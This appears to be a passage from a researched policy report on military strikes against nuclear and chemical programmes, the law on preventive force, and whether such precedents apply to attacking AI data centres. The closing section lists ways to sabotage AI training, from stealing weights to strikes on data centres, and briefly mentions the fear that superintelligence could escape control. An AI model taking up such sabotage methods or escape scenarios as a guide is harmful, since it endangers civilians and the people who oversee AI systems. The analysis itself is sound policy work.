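Syria fits the hypothesis. Iraq fits less easily, since its programme was still young in 1981 but grew after the raid. Iran had mastered the fuel cycle by the time it was attacked in 2025, and Braut-Hegghammer had named it as a country where an attack could speed up work on a bomb. Almost 18 months after the attack, nobody has reported that it did. She allows that a state's wider security also affects the outcome, which could explain both exceptions but would also make the hypothesis fit almost any result.

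### How much extra effort cancels out a strike?

The target's response to a strike can matter more than the damage. Suppose a government's programme is six years from completion at its present pace, and a strike destroys three years' worth of work. At the same pace, the government will finish in nine years, three years late. If it doubles its pace, it will finish in four and a half years, a year and a half earlier than if nobody had attacked.

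Let W be the years of work left before the strike, D the years of work destroyed, and E the effort afterwards as a multiple of the effort before. The programme finishes (W + D) / E years after the strike, so the delay is (W + D) / E − W, which is zero when E = (W + D) / W. Here W is 6 and D is 3, which gives 1.5, so a government that raises its effort by more than half finishes sooner than it would have without the strike.

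The result also depends on how fast the government reacts and on whether the attacker returns.

| What happens after the first strike | Years until the programme finishes | Compared with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Effort stays the same | 9 | 3 years late |
| Effort doubles at once | 4.5 | 1.5 years early |
| Effort doubles after two years | 5.5 | 6 months early |
| Effort doubles at once; a second strike three years later destroys another 3 years' worth | 6 | On time |
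| Effort doubles at once; a second strike three years later destroys only 1 year's worth | 5 | 1 year early |

If the target doubles its effort, then the attacker needs a second successful strike just to get back to the original date. To stop all progress, it would have to destroy three years' worth of work every 18 months. Each strike gives the target a reason to hide or bury what it rebuilds, so later strikes are likely to destroy less. Braut-Hegghammer also doubts that repeated strikes can be a lasting solution.

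Early attacks have historically worked better than late ones, although the formula seems to favour late attacks. If a strike destroys three years of work when only one year remains, the target must quadruple its effort to finish by the original date. If 12 years remain, an increase of a quarter is enough. But a late attack rarely destroys as large a share of the work, because by then the target has trained people, spare machines and perhaps a stock of bomb material, as Iran had in 2025, and bombs may miss all of them.

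In the model, more money and staff speed up a programme, but twice as many Syrian engineers could not have replaced a reactor that only North Korea would supply. The model also has leaders working steadily towards a bomb, which Germany's were not doing by the end of 1942. It leaves out the chance that something else will stop the programme during the delay, as the 1991 war did in Iraq. A strike can also reduce a government's effort, and if the government in the example halved its effort, it would finish 12 years late.

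Nobody has a reliable value of E for any real case. Iraq's programme is the best documented, but even its well-known staff and spending figures are not like-for-like comparisons.

### Chosen targets and interrupted outcomes

Attackers may prefer targets they can destroy with little effort or risk. Israel hit Iraq while Iraq was fighting Iran, and hit Syria when its programme depended on one building. The United States decided against attacking China, where its analysts had misidentified an important plant. The average result of completed attacks is therefore a poor guide to what attacks on Lop Nor or Yongbyon would have achieved, and probably too favourable.

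An opposite bias can also make bombing look less effective than it is. A government is more likely to attack when it thinks the other side's leader badly wants a bomb, and such a leader is also more likely to rebuild. Attackers would then have bombed mainly the programs whose leaders were hardest to discourage. There are too few cases to tell which bias is larger.

Other events interrupted most of the cases before the full effect of the attacks could be seen. Germany lost the war, a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait and then disarmed it, and Syria fell into civil war. Statisticians use the term censoring when observation stops before the outcome is known. If an attack delays a programme by four years but a war ends the programme in the third year, the attack's effect looks permanent. In Iran the outcome is still open.

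The samples also leave out whole kinds of operation. RUSI's study excludes sabotage, cyber attacks and assassinations because their methods and effects differ so much from those of air strikes. Lists of attacks that governments considered probably contain too many American plans and too few Soviet ones, because they depend on which governments have opened their archives.

### A wrong target: Al-Shifa, 1998

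Studies of attacks on nuclear programmes also provide little evidence about what happens when the intelligence is wrong and there is no programme. The clearest example involves chemical weapons. On 20 August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, two weeks after al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in East Africa. The Clinton administration said the factory had links to Osama bin Laden and to the production of VX, a nerve agent. Its main physical evidence was a soil sample that an agent had secretly taken near the plant. The sample reportedly contained EMPTA, a chemical that can be used to make VX.

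The factory was one of Sudan's main producers of drugs for people and livestock, though American officials said at first that they knew of no medicines it sold. A Saudi businessman had bought it a few months before the attack, apparently without American intelligence noticing. The United States froze his bank accounts after the attack, then released them in 1999 when he sued. No public evidence has since shown that the factory made chemical weapons, though several of the officials responsible continued to defend the decision to attack it.

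The missiles killed a watchman. The loss of medicines may have killed many more people, but nobody has counted them. Werner Daum, Germany's ambassador to Sudan at the time, guessed that several tens of thousands died, though Sudan could replace some of the medicines with imports.

An attack on a harmless factory does harm without delaying anything. The mistake is also hard to correct. The missiles destroyed much of the evidence of what the factory had been doing, and the United States opposed a UN investigation. Inspectors with access could have taken samples inside the building, and if they had misread the results, someone could have gone back and taken more.

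### Do strikes deter other states or teach them to hide?

After the 2025 bombing of Iran, the American strategist Matthew Kroenig argued that leaders elsewhere would hesitate before starting an illegal weapons programme. He suggested that the United States could make military force its declared policy against proliferation. The Hill's *Trump’s bombs won’t solve the nuclear proliferation problem* quotes him and replies that the attack depended on surprise, and that other countries would prepare defences and move their equipment if bunker-busting bombs became the usual American response.

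Some evidence supports Kroenig's view. Iran halted its secret weapons work in 2003 because of international pressure and the risk of attack, according to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*. Libya gave up its programme that December. But both decisions came soon after the United States invaded Iraq and overthrew its government, a much stronger warning than an air strike. The raid on Osirak did not deter Syria, which later built a reactor of its own.

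Syria took more care to conceal its reactor than Iraq had. Fuhrmann and Kreps think Iran probably learned from both raids to spread its facilities out. Dispersal would make a weapons programme harder to bomb, and it also protects a country's electricity supply. RUSI recommends a similar measure to the operators of ordinary nuclear power systems because many small plants make a less attractive target than a few large ones.

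The attacks of 2025 may also discourage states from declaring their nuclear plants. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* notes that Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan were all declared and under safeguards. Other governments could conclude that declaring a plant to inspectors also reveals its location to attackers. A state that can already make bomb material could conclude that it is dangerous to remain just short of a weapon. It might then scale back its program, or try to build a weapon quickly and in secret.

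Some states have also considered retaliating in kind. After the Osirak raid, Libya wanted to bomb Israel's reactor at Dimona and asked Iraq and the Soviet Union for help, but neither showed much interest.

The wider treaty system seemed to survive the first attack on Iran well. Four months later, Horschig (2025) argued in *What the Iran Strikes Mean for Nuclear Diplomacy* that the system was still strong and perhaps stronger than before. She wrote before the 2026 war and before Iran's parliament debated leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

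Deterrence and concealment are both hard to observe. A leader who quietly gives up on a bomb leaves few traces, and a well-hidden programme is missing from the data. Both effects could be real, with fewer states seeking a bomb and those that do hiding their work better. So far the evidence for concealment is stronger. Iraq dispersed its work after 1981, Syria disguised its reactor and Iran built inside mountains, whereas the best examples of deterrence followed an invasion.

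### The cases side by side

The table scores each case on delay, resolve, outside knowledge and escalation. It includes covert operations and chemical sites as well as attacks on nuclear facilities. The entries are judgements, and the last two are provisional. Al-Kibar comes closest to a success. Escalation varies most between targets. BESA Center's *Israel’s Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* points out that Iraq and Syria did not retaliate for Israel's raids, while Iran fired at civilian and strategic sites, including Dimona, in 2025.

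| Case | Delay to a weapon | Target's resolve afterwards | What outsiders could see afterwards | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vemork, 1942–44 | None to a bomb; probably slowed a reactor | Germany had already dropped the bomb | Allies still unsure of German aims in late 1944 | Within a world war; 80 deaths |
| Rocket engineers in Egypt, 1962–63 | Unknown, probably small | Egypt kept recruiting | Mossad neglected other targets | Diplomatic scandal, no war |
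| Sabotage and killings against Iraq, 1979–81 | Little | Project continued | Little change | None |
| Osirak, Iranian raid, 1980 | Little | No known change | Inspectors shut out for months | Within an existing war |
| Osirak, Israeli raid, 1981 | Disputed, possibly negative | Rose sharply | Inspectors saw declared sites and missed the secret work | No retaliation |
| Bushehr, 1984–88 | None known to a bomb; long for electricity | Iran kept the project | Little known effect | Within an existing war |
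| Iraq, 1991 | Blocked the crash programme; inspectors ended the rest | Fell under inspection and sanctions | Improved greatly under the ceasefire terms | Within a large war |
| Dimona, 1991 | None; the missiles missed | No known change | No known change | Within the same war |
| Zaafaraniyah, 1993 | Probably little; inspections were already under way | Iraq gave way on UN flights | Access resumed | No wider war |
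| Al-Shifa, 1998 | None; no confirmed weapons work | Not applicable | Much of the evidence destroyed | No war; loss of medicines |
| Iraq, December 1998 | Some for missiles, none known for a bomb | Iraq refused further inspections | No inspectors for almost four years | No immediate war; invasion in 2003 |
| Al-Kibar, 2007 | Long, perhaps permanent | No known attempt to rebuild | Syria razed the site and hid its uranium | No retaliation |
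| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | Probably a few months of enrichment | Iran replaced the machines | Inspectors kept their access | Suspected cyber attacks in reply |
| Killings of Iranian scientists, 2010–20 | Unknown | No clear weakening | Less access from 2021 | Attacks on Israeli diplomats, no war |
| Natanz explosions, 2020–21 | Unknown, probably short | Iran enriched to 60 per cent | Less access; cameras removed at Karaj | No open war |
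| Syrian chemical sites, 2017–18 | Little effect on stocks | Fewer gas attacks after 2018, for several possible reasons | No better access | No wider war |
| Iran, June 2025 | At least 18 months for known enrichment; unknown for a bomb | Unknown | Inspectors lost track of the most enriched uranium | Twelve days of war; about 1,090 deaths |
| Iran, from February 2026 | Little more for enrichment; perhaps more for building a weapon | Unknown under a new leader | Almost all remaining access lost | Regional war; reportedly at least 8,000 deaths |

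## Is it lawful to attack a facility in order to stop a technology?

An attack meant only to stop a technology is almost always illegal. The UN Charter allows a state to use force against another only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation, and the existence of a programme that might one day produce a weapon meets neither condition. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The law has not changed since then, although the Council has not condemned another attack on a nuclear programme.

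### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state. A short raid that takes no territory still breaks it, because the article also covers force used "in any other manner inconsistent with the Purposes of the United Nations". Threatening force is unlawful if using it would be, so the American threat that got Syria to surrender its declared chemicals in 2013 was probably illegal.

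The Security Council can authorise force if nine of its 15 members agree and none of the five permanent members vetoes it. In a 1990 resolution, it authorised "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. The United States bombed Iraq's nuclear sites under that authority, although lawyers still question what the sites had to do with Kuwait. The United States relied on the same resolution when it struck Zaafaraniyah in 1993, arguing that Iraq had revived the earlier permission by breaking the ceasefire terms in Resolution 687. The UN secretary-general had accepted this reasoning for a raid a few days earlier, but far fewer governments accepted it for the invasion of 2003. The weak point in the argument is that individual governments, not the Council, decided that Iraq's breach justified force.

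No UN Security Council resolution authorises force against Iran, as TRT World Research Centre's *The War on Iran and the Unravelling of Legal Order* points out. The American ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, cited past UN resolutions when he defended the attack of February 2026, according to AFP's *US, Israel defend strikes at UN as Iran alleges 'war crime'* (2026). Those resolutions imposed sanctions, and The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that Security Council members disagree on whether they are in force. The United States, Britain and France say they became binding again in 2025 under a procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal, and Russia and China say they did not.

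The other exception is self-defence. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself or an ally "if an armed attack occurs", without waiting for the Council's permission. The force must be necessary and proportionate.

### When is an attack imminent?

The strictest reading of Article 51 allows force only once the enemy's attack has begun. Most governments and scholars also accept force against an imminent attack. The classic test comes from the dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means".

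A half-built reactor cannot meet that test. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic, quoted in Middle East Eye, thinks Iran in 2026 did not meet even the broadest version of the test, because Iran had no nuclear weapon and there was no proof that its leaders would use one.

Nicholas Tsagourias, a law professor at Sheffield, argues for a looser test in Articles of War's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* (2025), because a state that waits until a nuclear strike is close may have no chance to stop it. He would ask whether a government has its last chance to prevent an attack, and put less weight on how soon the attack will come. He cites the Chatham House and Bethlehem Principles, which also consider how destructive the attack would be, the enemy's past conduct and whether there will be another chance to act. Britain, Australia and the United States have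 taken similar positions.

Tsagourias thinks Israel's attack of June 2025 was lawful because Iran and its allies had repeatedly attacked Israel, Iranian leaders had called for its destruction, and Grossi had said two months before the attack that Iran was months, not years, from a weapon.

Terry Gill, a specialist in military law at Amsterdam, replies in *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (Articles of War, 2025) that this would make self-defence "virtually synonymous with preventive war". In his view, even a generous test requires persuasive evidence that the enemy can attack in the foreseeable future, has taken concrete steps to do so and cannot be stopped any other way. He saw no public sign that Iran was preparing a nuclear attack, and Iranian negotiators were about to meet the Americans.

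An opportunity to attack can also disappear for reasons unrelated to an enemy attack, as it would have at Osirak once the reactor held fuel. Israel's 2025 attack partly took advantage of the damage it had done to Iran's air defences the previous October, which Iran would eventually have repaired. A rule that accepts such opportunities as grounds for attack would let a state attack because its rival is weak. Iran could use the same rule against Israel, which has nuclear weapons and has bombed Iran. India and Pakistan could have used it against each other in the 1980s. If every state had this right, every government with a feared programme would have more reason to strike first.

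In 2004 a UN panel suggested a different answer, in a passage that Iranians.global reproduces: a government with good evidence for preventive action should take that evidence to the Security Council. The panel argued that if the Council refuses to authorize action, there is by definition still time for persuasion, deterrence and containment. Supporters of a looser test can fairly object that a permanent member may veto the request for political reasons, and that containment is little use once the enemy has a bomb. But the Chatham House Principles also take into account the risk of misjudging the danger. That risk is greatest when a government acts early, as the United States found at Al-Shifa and again in Iraq in 2003.

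### Was Israel already at war with Iran?

Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (2025), by Cohen and Shany, defends Israel's June attack on Iran without loosening the imminence test. Cohen and Shany agree that preventive self-defence is unlawful, but argue that Israel and Iran had been at war since October 2023, because Iran supported the armed groups attacking Israel and had twice fired missiles at Israel directly. If so, Israel did not need a new justification for each operation, though its force still had to be necessary and proportionate.

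Milanovic objects that Israel's leaders gave a different reason, which was to prevent a future nuclear attack. He also doubts that bombing nuclear plants and killing Iran's military leadership could be a necessary and proportionate response to an occasional missile from an Iranian ally. Israel's own account was unclear. *Are Israel’s actions in Iran illegal?* reports that Israel's army called the operation "preemptive" and its ambassador called it "preventative". According to Just Security, Israel's 17 June letter to the Council did not expressly invoke self-defence.

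If Cohen and Shany are right, the attack was legal because a war had already started, so it would not be a precedent for attacking a state in peacetime over what it is building.

### From condemnation to silence

Governments have reacted to these attacks very unevenly. When Iran bombed Osirak in 1980, neither Iraq nor anyone else raised the matter at the UN. Israel bombed it nine months later, and the IAEA's board condemned that raid within five days. On 19 June 1981 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 487*, with the United States voting in favour.

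The resolution called the raid a "clear violation" of the Charter and a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. It asked Israel to put its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards "urgently" and declared that Iraq was entitled to "appropriate redress". But it imposed no sanctions and set no amount or deadline for the redress. Israel has still not opened Dimona to inspectors. The IAEA suspended technical assistance to Israel, but in 1982 its members rejected a proposal to suspend Israel itself, after the United States threatened to review its policy towards the agency.

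Iraq spent the following years denouncing Israel's raid at international meetings while bombing Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr. Iran complained, but the bombing drew no comparable condemnation. The difference had little to do with law and arose because Iraq had many diplomatic allies while Iran had few, and because other governments cared more about ending the war than about one power station.

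The attack on Al-Kibar drew even less reaction. Syria wrote to the UN about Israeli aircraft and bombs but did not mention the target or ask the Security Council to meet. After the American evidence became public, the IAEA's director general criticised both Israel and the United States, but he did not directly dispute Israel's right to act in self-defence. Israel had not publicly claimed that right, so other governments had no legal argument to accept or reject.

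### Iran before the Council and the IAEA

When the Security Council met after the American strikes of June 2025, the United States said it was acting in collective self-defence of Israel. Sierra Leone's delegate replied that the Council had not authorised the strikes and that there was no "clear invocation" of self-defence against an imminent attack, according to the UN summary. Pakistan and Algeria called such attacks illegal. Britain, France and Denmark mostly urged Iran to show restraint or negotiate. Russia and China backed a draft resolution that condemned the attacks without naming the attackers, but the Council never adopted it.

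The pattern repeated in February 2026. Colombia warned against "selective interpretations" of self-defence (UN, *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East*). But most Security Council members did not explicitly condemn the United States and Israel, according to PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026). Iran invoked Article 51 in a letter to the Council (Security Council Report, 2026) and fired at American bases in the Gulf. It also hit civilian sites in states that said they had taken no part in the war. The Council soon condemned those attacks in Resolution 2817 (UN, *Implement Peace Deal Now, Speakers Urge*, 2026).

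Iran's attacks on its neighbours deserved condemnation. But the Council did not judge the attack that started the war, and an American veto would have prevented it from doing so.

The IAEA's board likewise focused on Iran's failure to cooperate. In June 2026 it voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand that Iran account for its uranium (JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* (2026)). The September vote to refer Iran to the Council was 23 to 3. Al-Ahed News' *Iran Slams IAEA Resolution, Warns It Facilitates Ultimate Collapse of Non-Proliferation Regime* reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister complained that the attackers had disrupted inspections and then used the disruption as a pretext. His complaint was fair for the bombed plants, but Iran was also keeping inspectors out of sites that had not been bombed.

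### What the laws of war protect

Separate rules govern how states fight, whoever started the war. The two Additional Protocols of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, which are unrelated to the IAEA's Additional Protocol, give special protection to dams, dykes and "nuclear electrical generating stations". Armed forces may not attack them, even when they are military targets, if an attack could release radiation or floodwater and cause severe civilian losses. In wars between states, a nuclear power station loses this protection if it gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support.

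The protocols leave out research reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants and stores of spent fuel, although some of these could also release dangerous amounts of radiation. Osirak, al-Kibar, Natanz and Fordow would therefore not have qualified. Bushehr now qualifies because it is a working power station, and the first protocol also restricts attacks on military targets near it. But the United States and Iran signed the protocols without ratifying them, and Israel did not sign. Russia ratified them but still attacked and occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in 2022.

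The general rules against attacking civilian objects and causing excessive civilian harm still apply to facilities without special protection. Scientists are harder to classify. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross treats scientists' work as indirect participation. Tsagourias would make an exception for weapons scientists whom a state cannot easily replace. This would make civilians targets because of what they know, and attackers would usually rely on secret intelligence about the scientists' work.

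### The agreement between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan went much further than the protocols. On 31 December 1988 they agreed not to take or assist any action aimed at destroying or damaging each other's nuclear installations. The agreement covers power and research reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, fuel factories and large stores of radioactive material, whether civilian or military. Every 1 January the two governments exchange lists of the sites with their coordinates.

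India and Pakistan each considered attacking the other's nuclear sites in the 1980s, before they agreed not to and began exchanging lists of the sites. Neither is known to have attacked one since, even during the fighting of 1999 and 2025. The agreement may have helped, but neither country can check that the other's list is complete, and both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, which gave them a stronger reason for restraint.

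Israel and Iran could hardly copy this arrangement, because a government that still hopes to prevent its enemy from getting a bomb will not promise not to attack the enemy's nuclear facilities. By 1988 India and Pakistan each had a programme to protect and little hope of eliminating the other's.

### Would a general ban help?

After the Osirak raid, Sweden and others tried to add a ban on attacking nuclear facilities to a planned treaty on radiological weapons. Pakistan and most developing countries wanted the ban to cover every site, because a partial ban might imply that attacks on the rest were acceptable. The Netherlands and Sweden feared that a complete ban would shield secret weapons programmes. Japan suggested protecting only facilities under IAEA safeguards. The talks had lapsed by 1993. Two 2005 treaties dealt with attacks and sabotage by terrorists but exempted states' armed forces.

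In September 2025 Iran, Russia, China and others proposed an IAEA resolution against attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities. Iran withdrew the resolution after the United States warned that it might cut the agency's funding, according to Western diplomats cited in TRT World's *Iran retracts its UN resolution over nuclear site attacks* (2025). An American diplomat said the resolution would have lost overwhelmingly anyway. Iran has since called for an absolute ban on attacking safeguarded sites (Al-Ahed News' *Iran Demands Zero-Tolerance on Nuclear Strikes Attacks*).

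Japan's version is the most promising. It would have protected Osirak and Natanz but not al-Kibar, and it would encourage states to declare their plants, which the bombing of Iran has given them a reason to hide. It would need a rule for states that stop admitting inspectors, as Iran has. Otherwise a government could build everything it needed for a bomb under legal protection and then shut the inspectors out.

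Even a well-drafted treaty would probably not have prevented the attacks on Iran. Article 2(4) already forbids nearly all peacetime attacks, and the governments most likely to carry them out would have little reason to sign. A new treaty would add more protection in wartime, because Article 2(4) does not specify which targets armies must spare and the 1977 protocols protect few nuclear sites.

### Have repeated attacks changed the law?

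States can change customary law by acting in a new way, but only if they and others come to accept that the law permits it. Gill finds no such acceptance here. Neither silence over al-Kibar nor expressions of "understanding" count as acceptance. Most lawyers also regard the ban on force as a rule that only the international community as a whole can change.

The attackers have not asked for a new rule either. Israel in 1981 and the United States in 2025 claimed self-defence, and the United States in 1991 cited a Council resolution. A government that claims an existing exception accepts that the general ban on force applies to it. Waltz came closer to claiming a new right in February 2026, when he spoke of a principle that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon. But at the same meeting, Israel's ambassador said the operation complied with the Charter.

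Gill concedes that governments sometimes tolerate an illegal act because the emergency was real, negotiation had no chance and the force was limited. He suggests al-Kibar as a possible example, though Israel never tested whether inspectors or diplomats could have dealt with the reactor. He doubts that the 2025 bombing of Iran qualifies, since talks were under way and the attackers hit far more than the nuclear sites. The 2026 war is even harder to excuse on those grounds.

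The attacks have not made preventive force legal, but they have shown that a powerful state or its ally risks little by using it. The United States, which voted in 1981 to condemn an attack on a safeguarded nuclear site, attacked three such sites itself in 2025. Disputes over these attacks rarely reach a court because they are "too political, or too large", as Milanovic says in Prothom Alo's *Debate rages over legality of Israel's attack on Iran*. Other lawyers quoted there worry that governments which appear to endorse Israel's view of self-defence are weakening the rule against preventive force.

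## Do these precedents apply to AI data centres?

The nuclear cases are only a partial guide to attacks on AI data centres, and probably make such attacks look more useful than they would be. A large data centre is easier to find and damage than an enrichment plant inside a mountain. But its owner can keep copies of an AI model elsewhere, and the computing needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling. The United States and China, which do most of the advanced AI work, also have nuclear weapons. In March 2026 Iran showed that drones can put commercial data centres out of action for months, but it did this as part of a war, not to enforce a limit on AI.

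Developers train an AI model by running a huge calculation on thousands of specialised chips. The calculation adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. People who propose attacking data centres want to stop training before it produces superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Some fear that nobody could control such a system and that it would kill everyone, while others fear that a rival state would use it to dominate them.

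### Three proposals

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME magazine in 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for a worldwide moratorium. He wanted governments to shut down all large AI training runs and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. They would lower the cap as training methods improved and track every AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he wrote, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a breach of the moratorium more than a war.

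In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, rely on deterrence instead of a treaty. They argue that a state close to superintelligence endangers its rivals whether or not it can control the system, so the rivals will sabotage the project before it finishes. A government that expects this has little reason to start. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. They think the AI standoff largely exists already.

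| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights; secretly degrading a training run; making chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Disabling data centres or the power plants that supply them; deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres; threatening targets unrelated to AI |

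They expect that physical attacks will probably be unnecessary, and want governments to improve their cyberattacks to avoid bombing. They also recommend that rivals tell each other in advance what would provoke each step, build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them.

The most detailed proposal comes from MIRI's own staff. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor runs of more than 10²². They would keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a monitored facility. They would also restrict research that could make superintelligence easier to build.

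### When the draft treaty allows force

Article XII of the MIRI draft authorises "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A member may act if it has credible evidence that a state or other actor is breaking the treaty's rules to build or deploy superintelligence, or is about to. The target need not have joined the treaty. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies or when time is short, members must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

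The attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the attack to take territory, change a government or pursue wider military aims. It must stop when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, when the target verifiably gives up or destroys the chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat has passed. Other members promise not to answer a measured action with reprisals or sanctions.

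Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a nearly identical Article XII in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two versions differ mainly in who judges the attacker afterwards.

| | Scher and colleagues | Book's website |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the council | At first only the United States and China | 15 states, including the Security Council's five permanent members |
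| Approval of a short-notice inspection | Consensus | Majority |
| Review of a protective action | The council may penalise an unjustified attack | The same, with a report to a conference of all members |
| Voting on other matters | Consensus | Mostly by majority |

Under the consensus rule, the council apparently could not find against the United States or China without that country's agreement. Either country could also block an inspection of a suspected site on its territory. Majority voting would remove this veto but might make the treaty less attractive to the two countries whose membership matters most.

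In both versions, a single state can decide that its evidence is credible and attack before the council reviews the case. If the state acted on mistaken intelligence, as the United States did at Al-Shifa, the review would come only after the damage was done. The website version also makes a breach fairly easy to allege, because an accuser need not show what the model can do. Unauthorised training above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

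The ban on reprisals binds only members, so a country that never joined could still retaliate, as could its allies outside the treaty. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still face protective actions afterwards. These terms are much stricter than those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea left while it still had its spent fuel.

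Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the attacks on Iran in June 2025 as precedents for Article XII. These cases show that governments sometimes use force or sabotage to enforce technology bans, but they are poor evidence that doing so works. Inspectors lost access in both Iraq and Iran after the bombing.

The treaty remains a proposal, so a state that bombed a data centre on the basis of this draft would be enforcing a rule that nobody had accepted. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for the treaty did not exist. MIRI's *Summary*, written later, still calls it an example and predicts that governments will approach it in stages, perhaps beginning with a joint promise by the United States and China not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

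### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A drone strike nearby also damaged a third in Bahrain. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* calls the series of attacks unprecedented and notes that Iran may have been aiming at something else in Bahrain.

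The drones that hit Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain caused fires and power cuts, and the water used to fight the fires did further damage. Amazon divides its Emirati data centres into three zones so that one can fail without taking down the others. The strikes seriously impaired two of the three, according to *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* (Goel, 2026). People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. Amazon told customers to back up their data at once and consider moving their work to other regions.

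More than six months later, Amazon was still repairing the Emirati sites and had given no completion date. It had also concluded it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of the damaged zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. Most customers had already resumed work elsewhere from backups or surviving copies. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports permanent losses in Bahrain as well. Cruise missiles hit the Bahraini centre months after the first attack, and Iranian state media claimed they had destroyed it. Repairs have therefore taken so long because of the continuing war as well as the damage done in March.

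Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the centres to identify their role in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". By this account, Iran was concerned with how the centres might be helping its enemies fight. It did not claim to be stopping anyone from training an AI model or demand any limit on AI. This was wartime targeting, so it provides very little evidence of how a government would react to an attack meant to enforce a ban.

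### Is a data centre a lawful target in war?

Just Security's analysis covers only whether the data centres were lawful targets once Iran was fighting the Emirates and Bahrain, not whether Iran had any right to use force against those states. A building is a lawful target if its use, or its expected future use, contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A data centre that stores intelligence or runs military AI would qualify. A contract between a data centre's owner and an army is not enough, because the building itself has to serve the military.

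American forces use Amazon's cloud services. They also reportedly used Claude, an AI model that runs largely on Amazon's computers, during the war with Iran. But no public evidence shows whether the data centres that Iran hit were used for military work, by American forces or anyone else. American rules generally require government data to stay inside the United States or on military property. Running AI close to the fighting is a more plausible use, since distance slows the connection.

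The prevailing view is that an attacker who is unsure whether a building is civilian must treat it as civilian. Iran has a weak case if it did not know what the centres were doing, as its own explanation suggests.

Many data centres serve civilians and armed forces at once. The United States and Israel would treat the whole building as a military target and would not count damage to the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count that damage when judging whether the harm was excessive. It would also require the attacker to use a more precise method if one were feasible, such as a cyberattack on the military servers.

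These rules would make it hard to justify bombing a data centre for what it might create. A company training a civilian model contributes nothing to military action yet, and the possibility that an army will one day use the model is not enough to meet the test. The danger that the model will escape everyone's control does not fit the test at all. Article XII of the MIRI draft does not resolve this. It calls on members to minimise civilian harm "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which is looser than the customary duty to take all feasible precautions.

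### Finding a site and knowing what it does

Large data centres are hard to hide because satellites can see them and they use a great deal of electricity. Hendrycks and colleagues add that nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles. They estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the chips there would be especially difficult.

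A determined government might still pay to bury its data centres. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, and Emirati officials hinted at underground data centres after the drone strikes. The AI policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that developers may also find ways to spread training across many smaller sites.

A data centre's location does not reveal whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. The purpose of a centrifuge plant is ambiguous too, but inspectors can weigh the uranium and measure its enrichment. Nobody has a comparable measurement of how dangerous an AI model is. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can make a model considerably more capable after training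 it.

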